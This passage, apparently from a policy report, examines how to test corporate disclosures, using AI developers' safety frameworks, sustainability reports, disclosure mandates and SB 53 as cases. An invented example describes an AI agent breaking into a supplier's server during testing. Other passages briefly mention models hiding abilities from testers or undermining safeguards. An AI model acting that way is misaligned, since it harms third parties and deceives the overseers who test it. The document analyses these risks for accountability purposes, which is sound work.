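To apply the commitment test, the reader tries to describe an event that would break the promise. This is easy for a good promise, because the text specifies who must act, what triggers the duty, what they must do and by when. The reader should then ask who could see the breach, since a careless developer faces no consequences for a breach that nobody can detect.

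Julia Bingler and her co-authors automated part of this test for climate disclosures. They trained a language model to recognise paragraphs containing climate commitments and judge whether each commitment was specific. For example, "we aim to lead the transition to a low-carbon economy" is unspecific, while a promise to cut emissions from a company's plants by 30% by 2030 is specific. They then ran the model on 14,584 annual reports, from 2010 to 2020, by companies in the MSCI World share index, and calculated how much of each company's commitment language was unspecific, which they called "cheap talk".

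Companies with more cheap talk tended to have faster-growing emissions and more negative news coverage. Supporters of a voluntary disclosure initiative had more cheap talk, while companies that large investors had singled out for pressure on climate had less. These findings are useful for testing documents because they link vague wording to conduct outside the document, but they are only correlations. The model also scores how a target is worded, not how difficult it is to meet, so a company could score well by promising, very precisely, a cut it was going to make anyway.

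### Twelve safety frameworks scored

Stelling, Murray and most of their colleagues worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They manually applied something close to the commitment test to the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised one at the Seoul summit. Their 65 criteria come from an earlier paper, led by their co-author Siméon Campos, that adapted methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

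Each criterion has a checklist. One criterion requires a company to state the maximum risk it will accept for each type of harm, perhaps as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Scores run from 0%, where the framework doesn't mention the matter, to 100%. A commitment worded as "we may consider" scores lower than one worded as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for all 780 scores, so a company or critic can dispute any of them.

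Anthropic scored highest overall at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, G42 (a technology group from Abu Dhabi) at 24%, Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Microsoft and Amazon scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. Other rating bodies rank the companies differently.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Highest score | Score for copying the best peer on every criterion |
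|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting thresholds | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column is more informative than the low totals. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and a company could reasonably object to being scored against the nuclear power industry. The 54% is harder to object to, because some company has already put each practice it counts in writing.

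Still, one company's promise may be harder for another to make. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading developers. A company with weaker models can easily promise strict measures for very dangerous models, since it may never build one that triggers them.

### Discretion in the wording

The frameworks are fairly clear about who decides, but much less clear about what the decision has to be. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for describing how they decide whether to develop or release a model. On pausing development, however, most use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one briefly and continuing development. OpenAI's framework makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual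 risks".

Some thresholds depend on what competitors do. Meta's applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. If a rival has already released a model that can do the same, Meta's model may no longer meet the threshold, however dangerous both are. An outsider would therefore have to assess the rival's model as well to identify a breach.

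The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defends this approach by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards. That is a serious argument for allowing an exception, but not against promising to announce when the company relies on the exception and which rival model prompted it.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms that an outsider could verify. The definitions relied mostly on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". Measures against loss of control, where a model acts against the wishes of its developer or users, scored even lower, with a median of 6%. For these measures, companies tended to describe research they were doing or hoped to do. This may be an honest account of the state of the science, but there is no clear way to tell whether a company has broken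 a promise to do research.

Frameworks were most precise about security. A company that copied its best peer on every criterion would score 74% for protecting its models from theft, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse once a model is on the market. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams could borrow established rules from cybersecurity. Ethics codes were similarly most concrete about financial reporting, which also has established rules. Precise wording in one part of a document is therefore weak evidence about the rest.

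### How far to trust the scores

The study's main limitation, which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, is that they scored what companies wrote rather than what the companies did. A company with good safeguards and a short document may score below one with a long document that nobody follows. They also checked whether a framework contained a process, but not whether the process was any good. A developer can therefore score well for having a precise threshold, even one so high that a dangerous model stays below it.

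Some companies got partial marks for wording that fails the commitment test. One criterion asks whether a company keeps checking that its safeguards work after a model's release. Google DeepMind got 50% for it, though its framework said only that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.) xAI also got 50% for its leadership's stated commitment to managing risk, partly because of the sentence that any rival could have published. The quotations behind a score are a better guide to how much of a framework is enforceable than the percentage, because companies also get marks for mentioning a subject.

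SaferAI had also helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning, but it was still grading a document it had influenced against criteria that one of its team members had helped devise.

The scores also go out of date. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company released version 3 in February 2026 without the earlier promise to pause on its own if necessary, so the old score doesn't apply to it. Anthropic also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, but Stelling and colleagues scored the older policy because it was more comprehensive. Someone checking legal compliance should test the document the company published to satisfy the law, even if another contains better promises.

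Vague wording can be reasonably defended if a framework is mainly a tool for a company to learn how to manage unfamiliar risks. Staff then need room to change their minds, and strict rules written too early could direct their attention to the wrong danger. Stelling and colleagues accept this argument and conclude that current frameworks suit internal learning better than public accountability. But a company could stay flexible and still make itself accountable, for instance by reserving the right to change a rule while promising to follow the rule until it publishes the change.

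### Rewriting a vague clause

The clause on safety cases in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, published in September 2025, is a good candidate for rewriting because its subject is important. Safeguards that worked at launch can fail months later, when users have had time to find ways around them.

The word "may" in the clause leaves the company free to do nothing. "If deemed necessary" doesn't identify who decides or on what basis, and "post-market monitoring" could mean almost anything. The previous version used "will" instead of "may" but also set no deadline, so the company could always have answered a critic by saying the update was on its way.

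A version that the company could break might read:

> If we confirm that someone has bypassed a safeguard that a model's safety case relies on, we will retest that safeguard within 14 days and update the safety case within 30 days. We will confirm or reject every outside report of a bypass within 7 days. We will publish the date of each update and whether it changed our conclusion. If we miss the 30-day deadline, we will restrict the affected use of the model until we finish the update.

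Suppose an outside researcher reports a bypass on 1 March and the company confirms it on 5 March. If no dated update has appeared by 4 April, and the model is still available for the same use, the company has broken its promise. The researcher can check this without seeing the company's files, and the company doesn't have to publish how the bypass worked.

The new clause still has weaknesses. The company decides whether to confirm a report, so it could reject a good one. It could also retest quickly and badly to meet the deadline. However, if the company wrongly rejects a report, the researcher can say so in public and anyone can compare the two accounts, which would not have been possible under the original clause.

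### What did the report leave out?

A document can consist entirely of specific, accurate sentences and still mislead, because the company chose which facts to include. A counter-account tests for this by starting from outside evidence. Boiral applied the method on a large scale in his study of sustainability reports:

1. He took the 2007 reports of 23 companies, 11 in energy and 12 in mining, that had declared the Global Reporting Initiative's two highest application levels, A and A+.
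2. He sorted the contents of about 2,700 pages by GRI indicator, so that he could look up everything a company had reported about, say, discrimination or fines.
3. Five researchers searched for damaging events from the same year in newspapers, databases, government documents and the websites of campaign groups. They kept an event only if it fell under a GRI indicator and at least two independent sources had documented it. This left 116 events.
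4. For each event, he set the outside account beside whatever the company had written about it, and judged whether a reader of the report would have understood what had happened.

Companies reported only 10% of the events clearly. They left out 54% and gave an incomplete or distorted account of the other 36%. The study's summary describes 90% of the events as "not reported", which is too strong because that figure includes the partial accounts. *The quality of sustainability reports and impression management* (Diouf and Boiral, 2017) uses the more accurate phrase "not clearly reported".

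BP's report clearly disclosed, though briefly, a $12 million fine and a period of probation in Alaska. RWE, a German energy company, gave a partial account of a European Commission investigation into whether it had illegally kept competitors out of a regional gas market. Its report stressed its commitment to fair competition and mentioned only that the Commission wanted independent companies to run distribution networks. Shell left out the French competition authority's accusation that it had colluded with other oil companies over the price of kerosene on Réunion.

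The weak point of a counter-account is the outside record. Reporters and campaigners watch large companies more closely, so those companies have more known events to omit. Boiral's team could read only English, Spanish and French, so it probably missed events that only the Korean or Russian press had covered. It also included accusations that might have turned out to be unfounded. Boiral answers that the GRI asked companies to respond to outside criticism even if they disagreed with it. That is fair, but leaving out a lawsuit the company expects to win is less serious than leaving out an oil spill.

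The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether companies with lower application levels were more or less open. It covers a single year in two industries with unusually bad reputations. These are good reasons not to apply the 90% figure to other companies, though they do little to weaken the finding about the 23 companies studied.

### A cheaper check that nobody made

The full method is slow. Boiral's team spent nearly two years collecting and analyzing data, which included classifying more than 1,200 photographs. A quicker check is to compare what a company claims to have covered with what its report contains. Most sustainability reports that follow the GRI include an index that lists each indicator and where to find it.

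Researchers at Vienna University tested such claims, according to Baker, a columnist on corporate responsibility. They found that 86% of companies claimed to report on the main workforce indicators, but only 11% supplied everything those indicators required. For human rights, 62% claimed to report on the indicators and 20% supplied everything required.

Baker is most struck that nobody had noticed. He infers that nobody wanted the information, and thinks about half of a standard sustainability report is of no interest to anyone. Readers may instead have seen the claim in the index and assumed that somebody else had checked it.

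Diouf and Boiral interviewed 33 people in Canada who worked in or advised on socially responsible investment. These readers tended to think that companies used their reports to promote good news and obscure bad news. But an investor can't tell from this general suspicion what a particular company has left out.

The same check would work for safety frameworks under California's law. An outsider could list the ten statutory topics, find the developer's passage on each, and check whether it gives the required information. A sentence about the company's strong security culture, for example, wouldn't explain how it secures unreleased model weights.

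### Omissions when the harm hasn't happened yet

Boiral could start from spills, fines and lawsuits because they had already happened. Most of the harms that safety frameworks address have not happened, so there is no similar list of events. One alternative is to list the risks that experts consider serious and check which ones companies mention.

In *Unmitigated*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT FutureTech (2026) checked whether 200 of the world's largest listed companies acknowledged any of 24 AI risks in their public documents. They took the 100 largest companies by market value and a random 100 from the next 900, and collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model classified the documents first, and people reviewed its classifications. The researchers also emailed the companies they could find contact details for, inviting them to correct errors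 or supply missing documents, though only 16 replied. This step is worth copying in a counter-account, since it catches mistakes and makes it harder for a company to complain afterwards.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. Thirteen of the 100 develop general-purpose AI models, and of these, 11 (85%) acknowledged the risk of discrimination but only 2 (15%) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI systems that act against human goals or values. None of the 100 mentioned the risk that competition would push developers to release unsafe systems.

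The researchers compared these results with a survey of 272 AI risk experts and found no significant relationship between how severe the experts considered a risk and how many companies acknowledged it. They suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect those that would mostly harm other people. Companies' decades of experience with discrimination law may also help explain the difference.

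The sample included only 13 developers, so one more acknowledgement of misalignment would have raised the share from 15% to 23%. More importantly, it covers only listed companies, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. OpenAI's framework does address several dangers of this kind, including models that hide their abilities from testers or undermine safeguards. The 15% therefore doesn't represent frontier developers as a group. It also measures what companies acknowledge, as Saeri and colleagues stress, and a company that mentions misalignment may have done nothing about it.

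Expert lists can also be wrong about which risks matter, so a company may have a good reason for leaving a listed risk out of its framework. Readers can judge that reason only if the company gives it, and few do. When Stelling and colleagues checked whether frameworks explained why they excluded particular risks, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%.

Cohere at least stated openly that it excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and models that act or copy themselves without human control. It argued that studies of those dangers were still immature. A critic who finds this argument weak can respond to it, which would be impossible if Cohere had left out the risks without explanation.

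### Checking releases and incidents at AI companies

The simplest counter-account of an AI developer compares the models it has released with the documents it has published. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. California now requires a transparency report with each new model, so anyone can make the same comparison for every developer the law covers.

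Incidents take more work to check, particularly those involving a developer's own AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision). The outsider needs to establish when the incident happened, when the developer learned of it, when each side first made it public, and which company document describes it. A company that reports an incident before anyone else has shown some willingness to publish bad news, while one that reports it only after the victim or a journalist has done so may just be responding to pressure.

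In an invented example, an agent breaks into a supplier's server on 3 March while its developer is testing it in-house. The supplier announces the break-in on 9 March without knowing who was responsible. On 20 March a newspaper identifies the developer, and the next day the developer publishes a full account on its blog. In June it releases the model with a transparency report that describes the tests as "completed successfully".

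| Document | Date | What it contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's announcement | 9 March | The break-in, but not the cause | First public report |
| Newspaper article | 20 March | The developer's responsibility | First to identify the developer |
| Developer's blog post | 21 March | The incident, its cause and the response | Clear, but after outsiders |
| Developer's transparency report | June | Successful tests, with no mention of the incident | Omitted |

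The developer disclosed the incident on its blog once it had little choice, then left it out of the transparency report, the document that customers were most likely to consult when deciding whether to use the model. A critic who read only one of the two would get a partly wrong impression of how open the developer was.

Two features of AI make these checks less reliable than they were for mines and oil companies. People who live near a mine can see or smell a spill, but often only the developer knows what its AI agents did, so a clean outside record may mean that nobody else could have noticed a problem. The authorities may also know about incidents that the public doesn't. As Saeri and colleagues point out, developers in California must report critical safety incidents to a state agency, which doesn't make the reports public, and the EU requires developers of the most powerful models to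 report serious incidents to its AI Office. An outsider who finds no public account of an incident can fairly conclude that the developer didn't tell the public, but the developer may still have told the authorities.

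## Deciding whether to make disclosure mandatory

A law can make a company publish a document, but whether the company then behaves better depends largely on how other people respond. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil study "targeted transparency", their term for rules that make organisations publish specific facts to change specific behaviour. In their account, people read the facts and act on them, for example by buying from someone else. The organisation notices and changes its conduct to get a better reaction next time.

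Since 1998, for example, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade where customers can see it before they go in. Diners favoured restaurants with good grades, and owners cleaned their kitchens. The inspectors' findings would have been just as accurate if the county had only kept them on file, but few diners would have looked for them.

Disclosure can fail to improve a company's conduct at any step. Perhaps nobody reads the information, or its readers don't understand it or have no influence over the company. The company may also find it cheaper to improve the report than the practices it describes.

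Researchers can measure a disclosure law's effect by comparing companies it covers with similar companies it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the law caused any extra change among the covered companies. Three such studies provide much of the best evidence that disclosure mandates change conduct.

### Mine safety in the United States

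In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by requiring, in a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, that mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) list their safety violations in their financial reports. If an inspector found an imminent danger, the owner also had to file a notice within four business days.

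The federal mine regulator had been posting its inspection records online since 2000, usually within a day, although Senator Jay Rockefeller, who introduced the section, complained that "there is no requirement to publicly disclose safety records". The new law only put the same facts where investors would see them, so its effects show how much difference it makes to display public information more prominently.

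*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared about 2,700 mines whose owners had to report with about 23,500 whose owners didn't. Relative to the other mines, the reporting mines had an 11% fall in citations for safety violations and a 13% fall in injuries. These improvements came with lower output per hour in coal mines, where output is easy to measure, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

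The fall in injuries suggests that the mines became safer, although mine operators report injuries to the regulator themselves and may have missed some. Citations could also have fallen because inspectors became more lenient once a serious citation had to appear in a financial report. Restaurant inspectors gave more scores just above the cut-offs when they knew that customers would see the grades. But if mine inspectors had been downgrading serious citations, the milder ones that owners could leave out of their reports would have increased, and Christensen and colleagues found no such rise.

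A second worry is that public anger after the disaster put more pressure on big listed companies than on private ones. To check this, the researchers looked at a 2006 safety law that Congress also passed after fatal accidents but applied to every mine. The two groups of mines responded to it in the same way.

Evidence also supports each step between publication and safer mines. When a company filed a notice of imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41% on average. Mutual funds reduced their holdings, especially funds that advertised socially responsible investment. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019), a review of research on such mandates, reports that banks, brokers and similar firms accounted for about half of the downloads of these notices and the news media for about a quarter. The notices therefore reached people who could cost the company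 money or embarrass its managers.

### Carbon emissions in the United Kingdom

In 2013 the UK began requiring listed companies to state their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. The underlying facts were already public in this case too. The EU's emissions trading system published figures for each large industrial plant, but anyone who wanted a company's total had to work out which plants it owned and add them up.

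*The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compares companies covered by the UK law with listed companies elsewhere in Europe from 2009 to 2018. It uses plant figures that outside verifiers had checked both before and after the law, so it doesn't rely on what companies chose to report. It leaves out power stations because the UK also raised the carbon price for electricity producers in 2013. It finds that the companies covered by the law cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no statistically significant change in their profit margins.

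However, only 24 UK companies remained in the sample, and the gap between them and the others closed after about two years. The other European companies may have caught up, in which case the UK law made some cuts happen sooner, or the UK companies may have slipped back. Either way, the law doesn't seem to have had a lasting effect on the UK companies' emissions levels.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. In an earlier draft of the same paper, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020) estimated a cut of 14–18% and a 9% rise in production costs. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) put the effect of the same law at about 16%, but its data came partly from companies' voluntary reports and partly from commercial estimates. The 8% figure is based on better data but is still imprecise.

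Under the UK law, companies with many plants in several industries and countries cut their emissions by less than simpler companies did, which suggests that simpler companies find it easier to respond.

### Social responsibility reports in China

The Chinese mandate was much less specific. In 2008 the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges required companies in two share indices to publish annual reports on their social responsibility, covering subjects such as pollution, consumer protection and social welfare. The companies didn't have to spend anything on those subjects. *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities* (Chen, Hung and Wang, 2018) found that they became less profitable than companies outside the mandate.

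Pollution also fell in the cities with the most companies under the mandate. According to HKUST's *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), a university summary of the research, industrial wastewater there fell by 28% between 2006 and 2011 and sulphur dioxide emissions by 24%. These figures aren't comparable with the UK's 8%, because the summary presents them as changes over time, not differences from other cities. The Chinese government also had a national target to cut sulphur dioxide by 10% between 2005 and 2010, so some of the fall would have happened anyway.

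The most useful finding is that state-owned companies accounted for most of the lost profit, while other companies accounted for most of the fall in pollution. Managers at state-owned companies spent more on staff protection and public relations, which may have pleased officials without reducing pollution. A regulator that judged the mandate by companies' spending on social responsibility would have mistaken the state-owned companies for its successes.

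Companies can also concentrate on the topics they must report and neglect others. China later required some companies to report what they did to reduce poverty, in addition to their general reports. Jiang, Kang and colleagues found in *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure* that these companies spent much more on fighting poverty but also polluted more. Pollution rose mainly at companies that were short of money or faced fierce competition. An AI developer under the same pressures might move safety staff from dangers the legislature hadn't thought of to the topics listed in the law.

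### Conflict minerals, where disclosure did little

The Dodd-Frank Act contained another disclosure rule with a social purpose. Companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold have to investigate whether the metal came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or a neighbouring country, and report what they find. Congress hoped that public attention would make companies stop buying from mines that funded armed groups. More than 700 people and organisations commented on the SEC's draft rule, and most of the letters came from humanitarian groups and members of the public who supported its aim.

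Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* discusses the two rules together and concludes that this approach to social change is working, but its evidence comes from the mine-safety research. The record on conflict minerals is much worse. When the US Government Accountability Office examined a sample of the first reports, filed in 2014, about two-thirds of the companies could not tell whether their minerals came from the region. Ten years later, the office found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo, and found that violence had spread around small informal gold mines. Other researchers have linked the law to higher infant mortality near the affected mines, probably because families lost income when foreign buyers stayed away. But the Congolese government banned mining in the region for about six months at around the same time, so the law's effect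 is hard to separate from the ban's.

The rule did change some corporate conduct. Electronics companies, for instance, set up a shared programme to audit the smelters that process their metals. But a phone maker may be half a dozen transactions away from a mine and can't see or control what happens there the way a mine owner can. Militias could also move to gold, which is easy to smuggle, or tax something else, so even companies that followed the rule carefully had little power over the outcome Congress cared about.

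### When mandates work, and what they cost

Christensen, Hail and Leuz identify several conditions a mandate must meet to put useful pressure on companies. The standards must be specific enough, and the authorities must enforce them well enough, that companies reveal their poor records. Those companies must not already be disclosing the bad news voluntarily. The people who could put pressure on them must be able to understand and use the information. The example of conflict minerals suggests that companies must also be able to change the outcome. Downar and colleagues cite similar criteria from other researchers, who add that managers must have a motive to improve the outcome.

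Disclosure can change a company's behavior even if no campaigner or fund manager reads it, because managers also compare themselves with competitors. A study in the review found that after the US government required thousands of factories to report their greenhouse gas emissions in 2010, factories whose emissions had been largely unknown cut them by 7.9%. The study also found signs that managers had learned from the figures how their own factories compared with others.

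The review also covers the EU's 2014 reporting directive, which first applied to the 2017 financial year. Companies expanded their work in the areas the directive covers before they had to report on it, and the increase was largest among those that had been doing the least. So a mandate can influence laggards even before it applies.

Most studies that found better conduct also found lower productivity, profits or market share. Publishing can also reveal useful techniques to competitors, which gives companies less reason to invent them. When a measure is noisy, a careful company may have a bad year by chance and then spend money on improving the number.

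Risky work can also move to companies that the law doesn't cover. Mine owners subject to the safety rule were more likely than others to shut dangerous mines. Those closures make miners safer unless production shifts to a private owner who doesn't have to report. When the EU and Canada made oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to foreign governments, those companies invested less, and some of the investment went to competitors from places without such a rule.

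Christensen, Hail and Leuz warn against generalising from the successes, because most of the studies concern a few specific items, which legislators often chose to change conduct. They also doubt that disclosure is the right tool for every danger. The US Federal Aviation Administration regulates airline safety directly, rather than making airlines publish safety data and leaving passengers to choose between them, because few passengers could judge the data. This example counts against relying mainly on disclosure to address catastrophic AI risk.

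### Mandates can be reversed

Legislators and regulators may also withdraw a disclosure rule before anyone can find out whether it works. Several of the largest sustainability mandates have met this fate, or come close to it:

| Rule | What companies had to disclose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| EU Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (2022) | Social and environmental performance, under detailed standards | The EU postponed the duty for most companies in April 2025. A later "omnibus" law, which it adopted in February 2026, removed most of them from the directive. Those that remain must report from the 2027 financial year. |
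| SEC climate rule (March 2024) | Material climate risks and, for larger companies, some emissions | It has never taken effect. The SEC suspended it in April 2024 after several lawsuits, and under new leadership stopped defending it in March 2025. |
| California SB 253 (2023) | Emissions of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in the state | A federal judge declined to block it. The state set August 10, 2026 as the deadline for the first reports, which cover direct emissions and purchased energy. Reports on supply chains come later. |
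| California SB 261 (2023) | Climate-related financial risks of companies with more than $500 million in revenue | An appeals court suspended it in November 2025, weeks before the first deadline, while it considered a challenge by business groups. The state said it would not enforce that deadline, but accepted reports from companies that chose to file. |

The reversals had different causes. The European Commission argued that reporting was costing companies too much and making them less competitive. The SEC changed its position after a presidential election. In California, business groups argued that the state was violating the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak on a contested subject.

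Companies have successfully argued that disclosure laws violate their free speech rights by compelling them to speak. A federal appeals court struck down the part of the conflict-minerals rule that made some companies state publicly that their products had not been found "conflict free". In 2024 another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Courts are generally more willing to let a state require companies to disclose plain facts than opinions. A company's carbon emissions figure is close to a plain fact, while its account of when an AI model becomes too dangerous involves a good deal of judgement. A developer could therefore try this argument against a law on safety frameworks, though a state could reply that its interest in preventing mass deaths is unusually strong.

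The state AI laws also face political opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Companies that expect a law to be struck down or overridden have less reason to build new testing programmes around it, even if they publish what it requires in the meantime.

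By contrast, the mine-safety rule is still in force. It is short and covers facts that a regulator already collects, so companies can comply cheaply. The EU's directive required far more information from far more companies, which gave many of them a reason to lobby against it.

### Do AI safety frameworks meet the conditions?

Saeri and colleagues argue for standard reports on AI risk, citing the UK's 8% cut in emissions as evidence of what disclosure can achieve. But those emissions had a common unit, and outside verifiers had checked them. Safety frameworks meet some conditions for a successful mandate much better than others.

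AI safety frameworks are weakest at providing specific, comparable facts. A mine owner has to report how many serious citations each mine received, so readers can compare a mine that had 4 with one that had 19. In a safety framework, a developer states what it intends to do if a model crosses a threshold the developer chose. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* describes this as "disclosure of intentions", as opposed to verified compliance.

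That criticism is fair for frameworks but too sweeping for SB 53 as a whole, because large developers must also summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. Those summaries are closer to the mine owners' reports, though each developer chooses its own tests. Stanford Law School also scored the law against ten principles of its own and gave it a zero for data stewardship, which includes intellectual property rights in training data and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

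The condition that poor performers aren't already disclosing is easier to meet. Before the law took effect, xAI had released a major model without a model card, and some developers' frameworks barely mentioned important risks. A mandate can add the most where careless developers were choosing not to disclose, and may add almost nothing for a developer that already published a detailed framework and full test results.

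Understanding the information is a more serious obstacle. A specialist can judge whether a test of a model's ability to help with biological weapons was demanding, but most business customers can't. Specialists can explain the information to them, as analysts do for investors, and Stelling and colleagues tried to do this by scoring 12 frameworks. But they could score only the text, so a customer who relied on the scores would still know little about the developer's conduct.

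Readers also need some power over the company. In the mining study, much of this power came from the stock market. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed when Saeri and colleagues drew their sample in December 2025, so mutual funds couldn't put the same kind of pressure on them. Customers can go elsewhere, but they might care more about capability, reliability or price than safety, and most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who had never bought anything from the developer. Governments have more power, as the Chinese example suggests, and so do employees whom a developer would struggle to replace. Drafters of a disclosure rule should therefore write it mainly for officials, specialists and staff, and not assume that concerned customers among the general public will put enough pressure on developers.

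AI developers have more control over the outcome than phone makers have over Congolese militias. They can run another test, delay a release or strengthen a safeguard. But unlike mine owners, who can't change the safety rules they are cited under, developers also write their own thresholds, so they can respond to criticism by changing what they promised.

Finally, the work can move out of the law's reach, to developers below the revenue threshold or to models kept in-house. A company that wanted to avoid awkward questions about a powerful model could use it internally for longer before releasing it, and only state officials would see a summary of the company's risk assessments.

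Disclosure may be most likely to change what companies do by letting them compare themselves with competitors. Christensen, Hail and Leuz expect companies to learn more from each other when they have to describe their activities and processes as well as their results, and safety frameworks mostly describe activities and processes. The industry is also small enough for each developer's safety staff to read every competitor's framework. They would find practices to copy, because a company whose framework included the best existing practice on each of Stelling and colleagues' criteria would score about three times as high as the median company did. However, a company might copy those practices into its framework without putting them into effect.

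### The case for a mandate anyway

Supporters can reply that a mandate is worth having even if it doesn't directly reduce risk. Without one, a company can withdraw its framework as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Many large banks made a similarly voluntary commitment when they joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, whose members promised to align their lending with climate targets. The biggest American banks left within a few weeks of the 2024 presidential election, others followed, and the alliance closed in October 2025.

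SB 53 makes that kind of exit illegal for a large developer, which must keep a framework in place, publish it and justify any material change. This does more to keep the document in place than to preserve the promises in it. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The law couldn't prevent this because that stronger promise was in Anthropic's voluntary policy, not its compliance framework.

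A legal duty might encourage weaker promises. Once a state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove any promise it might fail to keep. Anthropic's compliance framework was already less comprehensive than its voluntary policy when both were in force. That is only one company, but ethics codes also filled up with cautious wording that companies shared after Congress and the stock exchanges made the codes a practical necessity.

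SB 53's first year has produced at least one sign that outsiders will use the published frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Targeted transparency is supposed to begin this way, with somebody reading a framework and putting pressure on the developer, but the dispute isn't evidence that OpenAI made the model any safer as a result.

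It will be hard to tell whether SB 53 has changed conduct more widely. The mining study had thousands of mines for comparison and about three years of data from after the mandate took effect. SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and covers a handful of companies, most of which had already published frameworks. Some may also have changed their practices before the law took effect, as European companies did before their reporting duty began. The closest comparison group would be developers outside the law's reach, such as some in China, but they differ from American ones in many other ways.

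A legislature can reasonably require developers to publish safety frameworks, because a mandate keeps them from staying silent or abandoning the documents later, and complying costs little compared with training a frontier model. But it shouldn't expect a disclosure law that mostly covers plans to have an effect like the 13% fall in mining injuries. To get that kind of effect, it also has to require developers to disclose facts about what they did, such as which tests they completed before a release and which safeguards failed, and get those facts to people who can make a developer act on them.

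## Enforcing promises that companies write for themselves

A state can fine developers that break their promises, but a developer that writes its own framework can avoid most of these fines by promising less. Suppose a developer considers promising that an outside team will test each model for 30 days before release. It expects a 20% chance that a rival's launch will make it skip the test, a 50% chance that somebody would find out, and a $1 million fine if they did. The expected fine is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000. The developer will make the promise if it expects to gain more than that, perhaps by reassuring a large customer.

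If the state raises the fine to $100 million and nothing else changes, the expected cost rises to $10 million. The developer can reduce that cost by keeping the promise, which is the purpose of the fine, or by never making it. Its choice depends partly on what it would lose by publishing a weaker framework. Under the state AI laws, it would lose little because it can describe almost any approach to each required topic.

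### The waiver rule that followed Enron

Enron's board waived the company's ethics code for its chief financial officer, and the public learned of the waiver only after the company collapsed. Congress wrote section 406 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act so that investors would hear of such waivers promptly. According to FindLaw's *Corporate Ethics and Sarbanes-Oxley*, the SEC's original rules gave a company five business days to disclose any waiver for its chief executive or senior financial officers, including the date and the recipient's name.

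In *Placebo Ethics*, Rodrigues and Stegemoller (2010) found one disclosed waiver in five years among 200 randomly chosen listed companies.

That could have meant executives were behaving well, so the researchers checked it against disclosures made under another rule. American listed companies must also report significant deals with their own executives, whatever their ethics codes contain. If a company reported renting an office from its chief executive, and its code prohibited such conflicts of interest, it should also have disclosed a waiver.

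Rodrigues and Stegemoller found 33 cases where a company appeared to have broken section 406. In another 70, the company had nothing to disclose because its code was too weak to prohibit the kind of conflict behind the Enron scandal. Weak codes accounted for about two-thirds of the 103 missing disclosures.

Investors seem to have learned little from the waivers that companies did disclose. Rodrigues and Stegemoller found that companies disclosed only 36 in the six years after the Act passed, and share prices generally didn't react to them. They infer that companies used formal waivers for harmless deals and disclosed more troubling deals less openly, if at all.

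These counts depend on judgements about what each code prohibited. In an earlier version covering four years, Rodrigues and Stegemoller reported 30 apparent violations and 74 diluted codes. Some of the lenient codes may also have been lenient from the start.

### When an exception isn't a waiver

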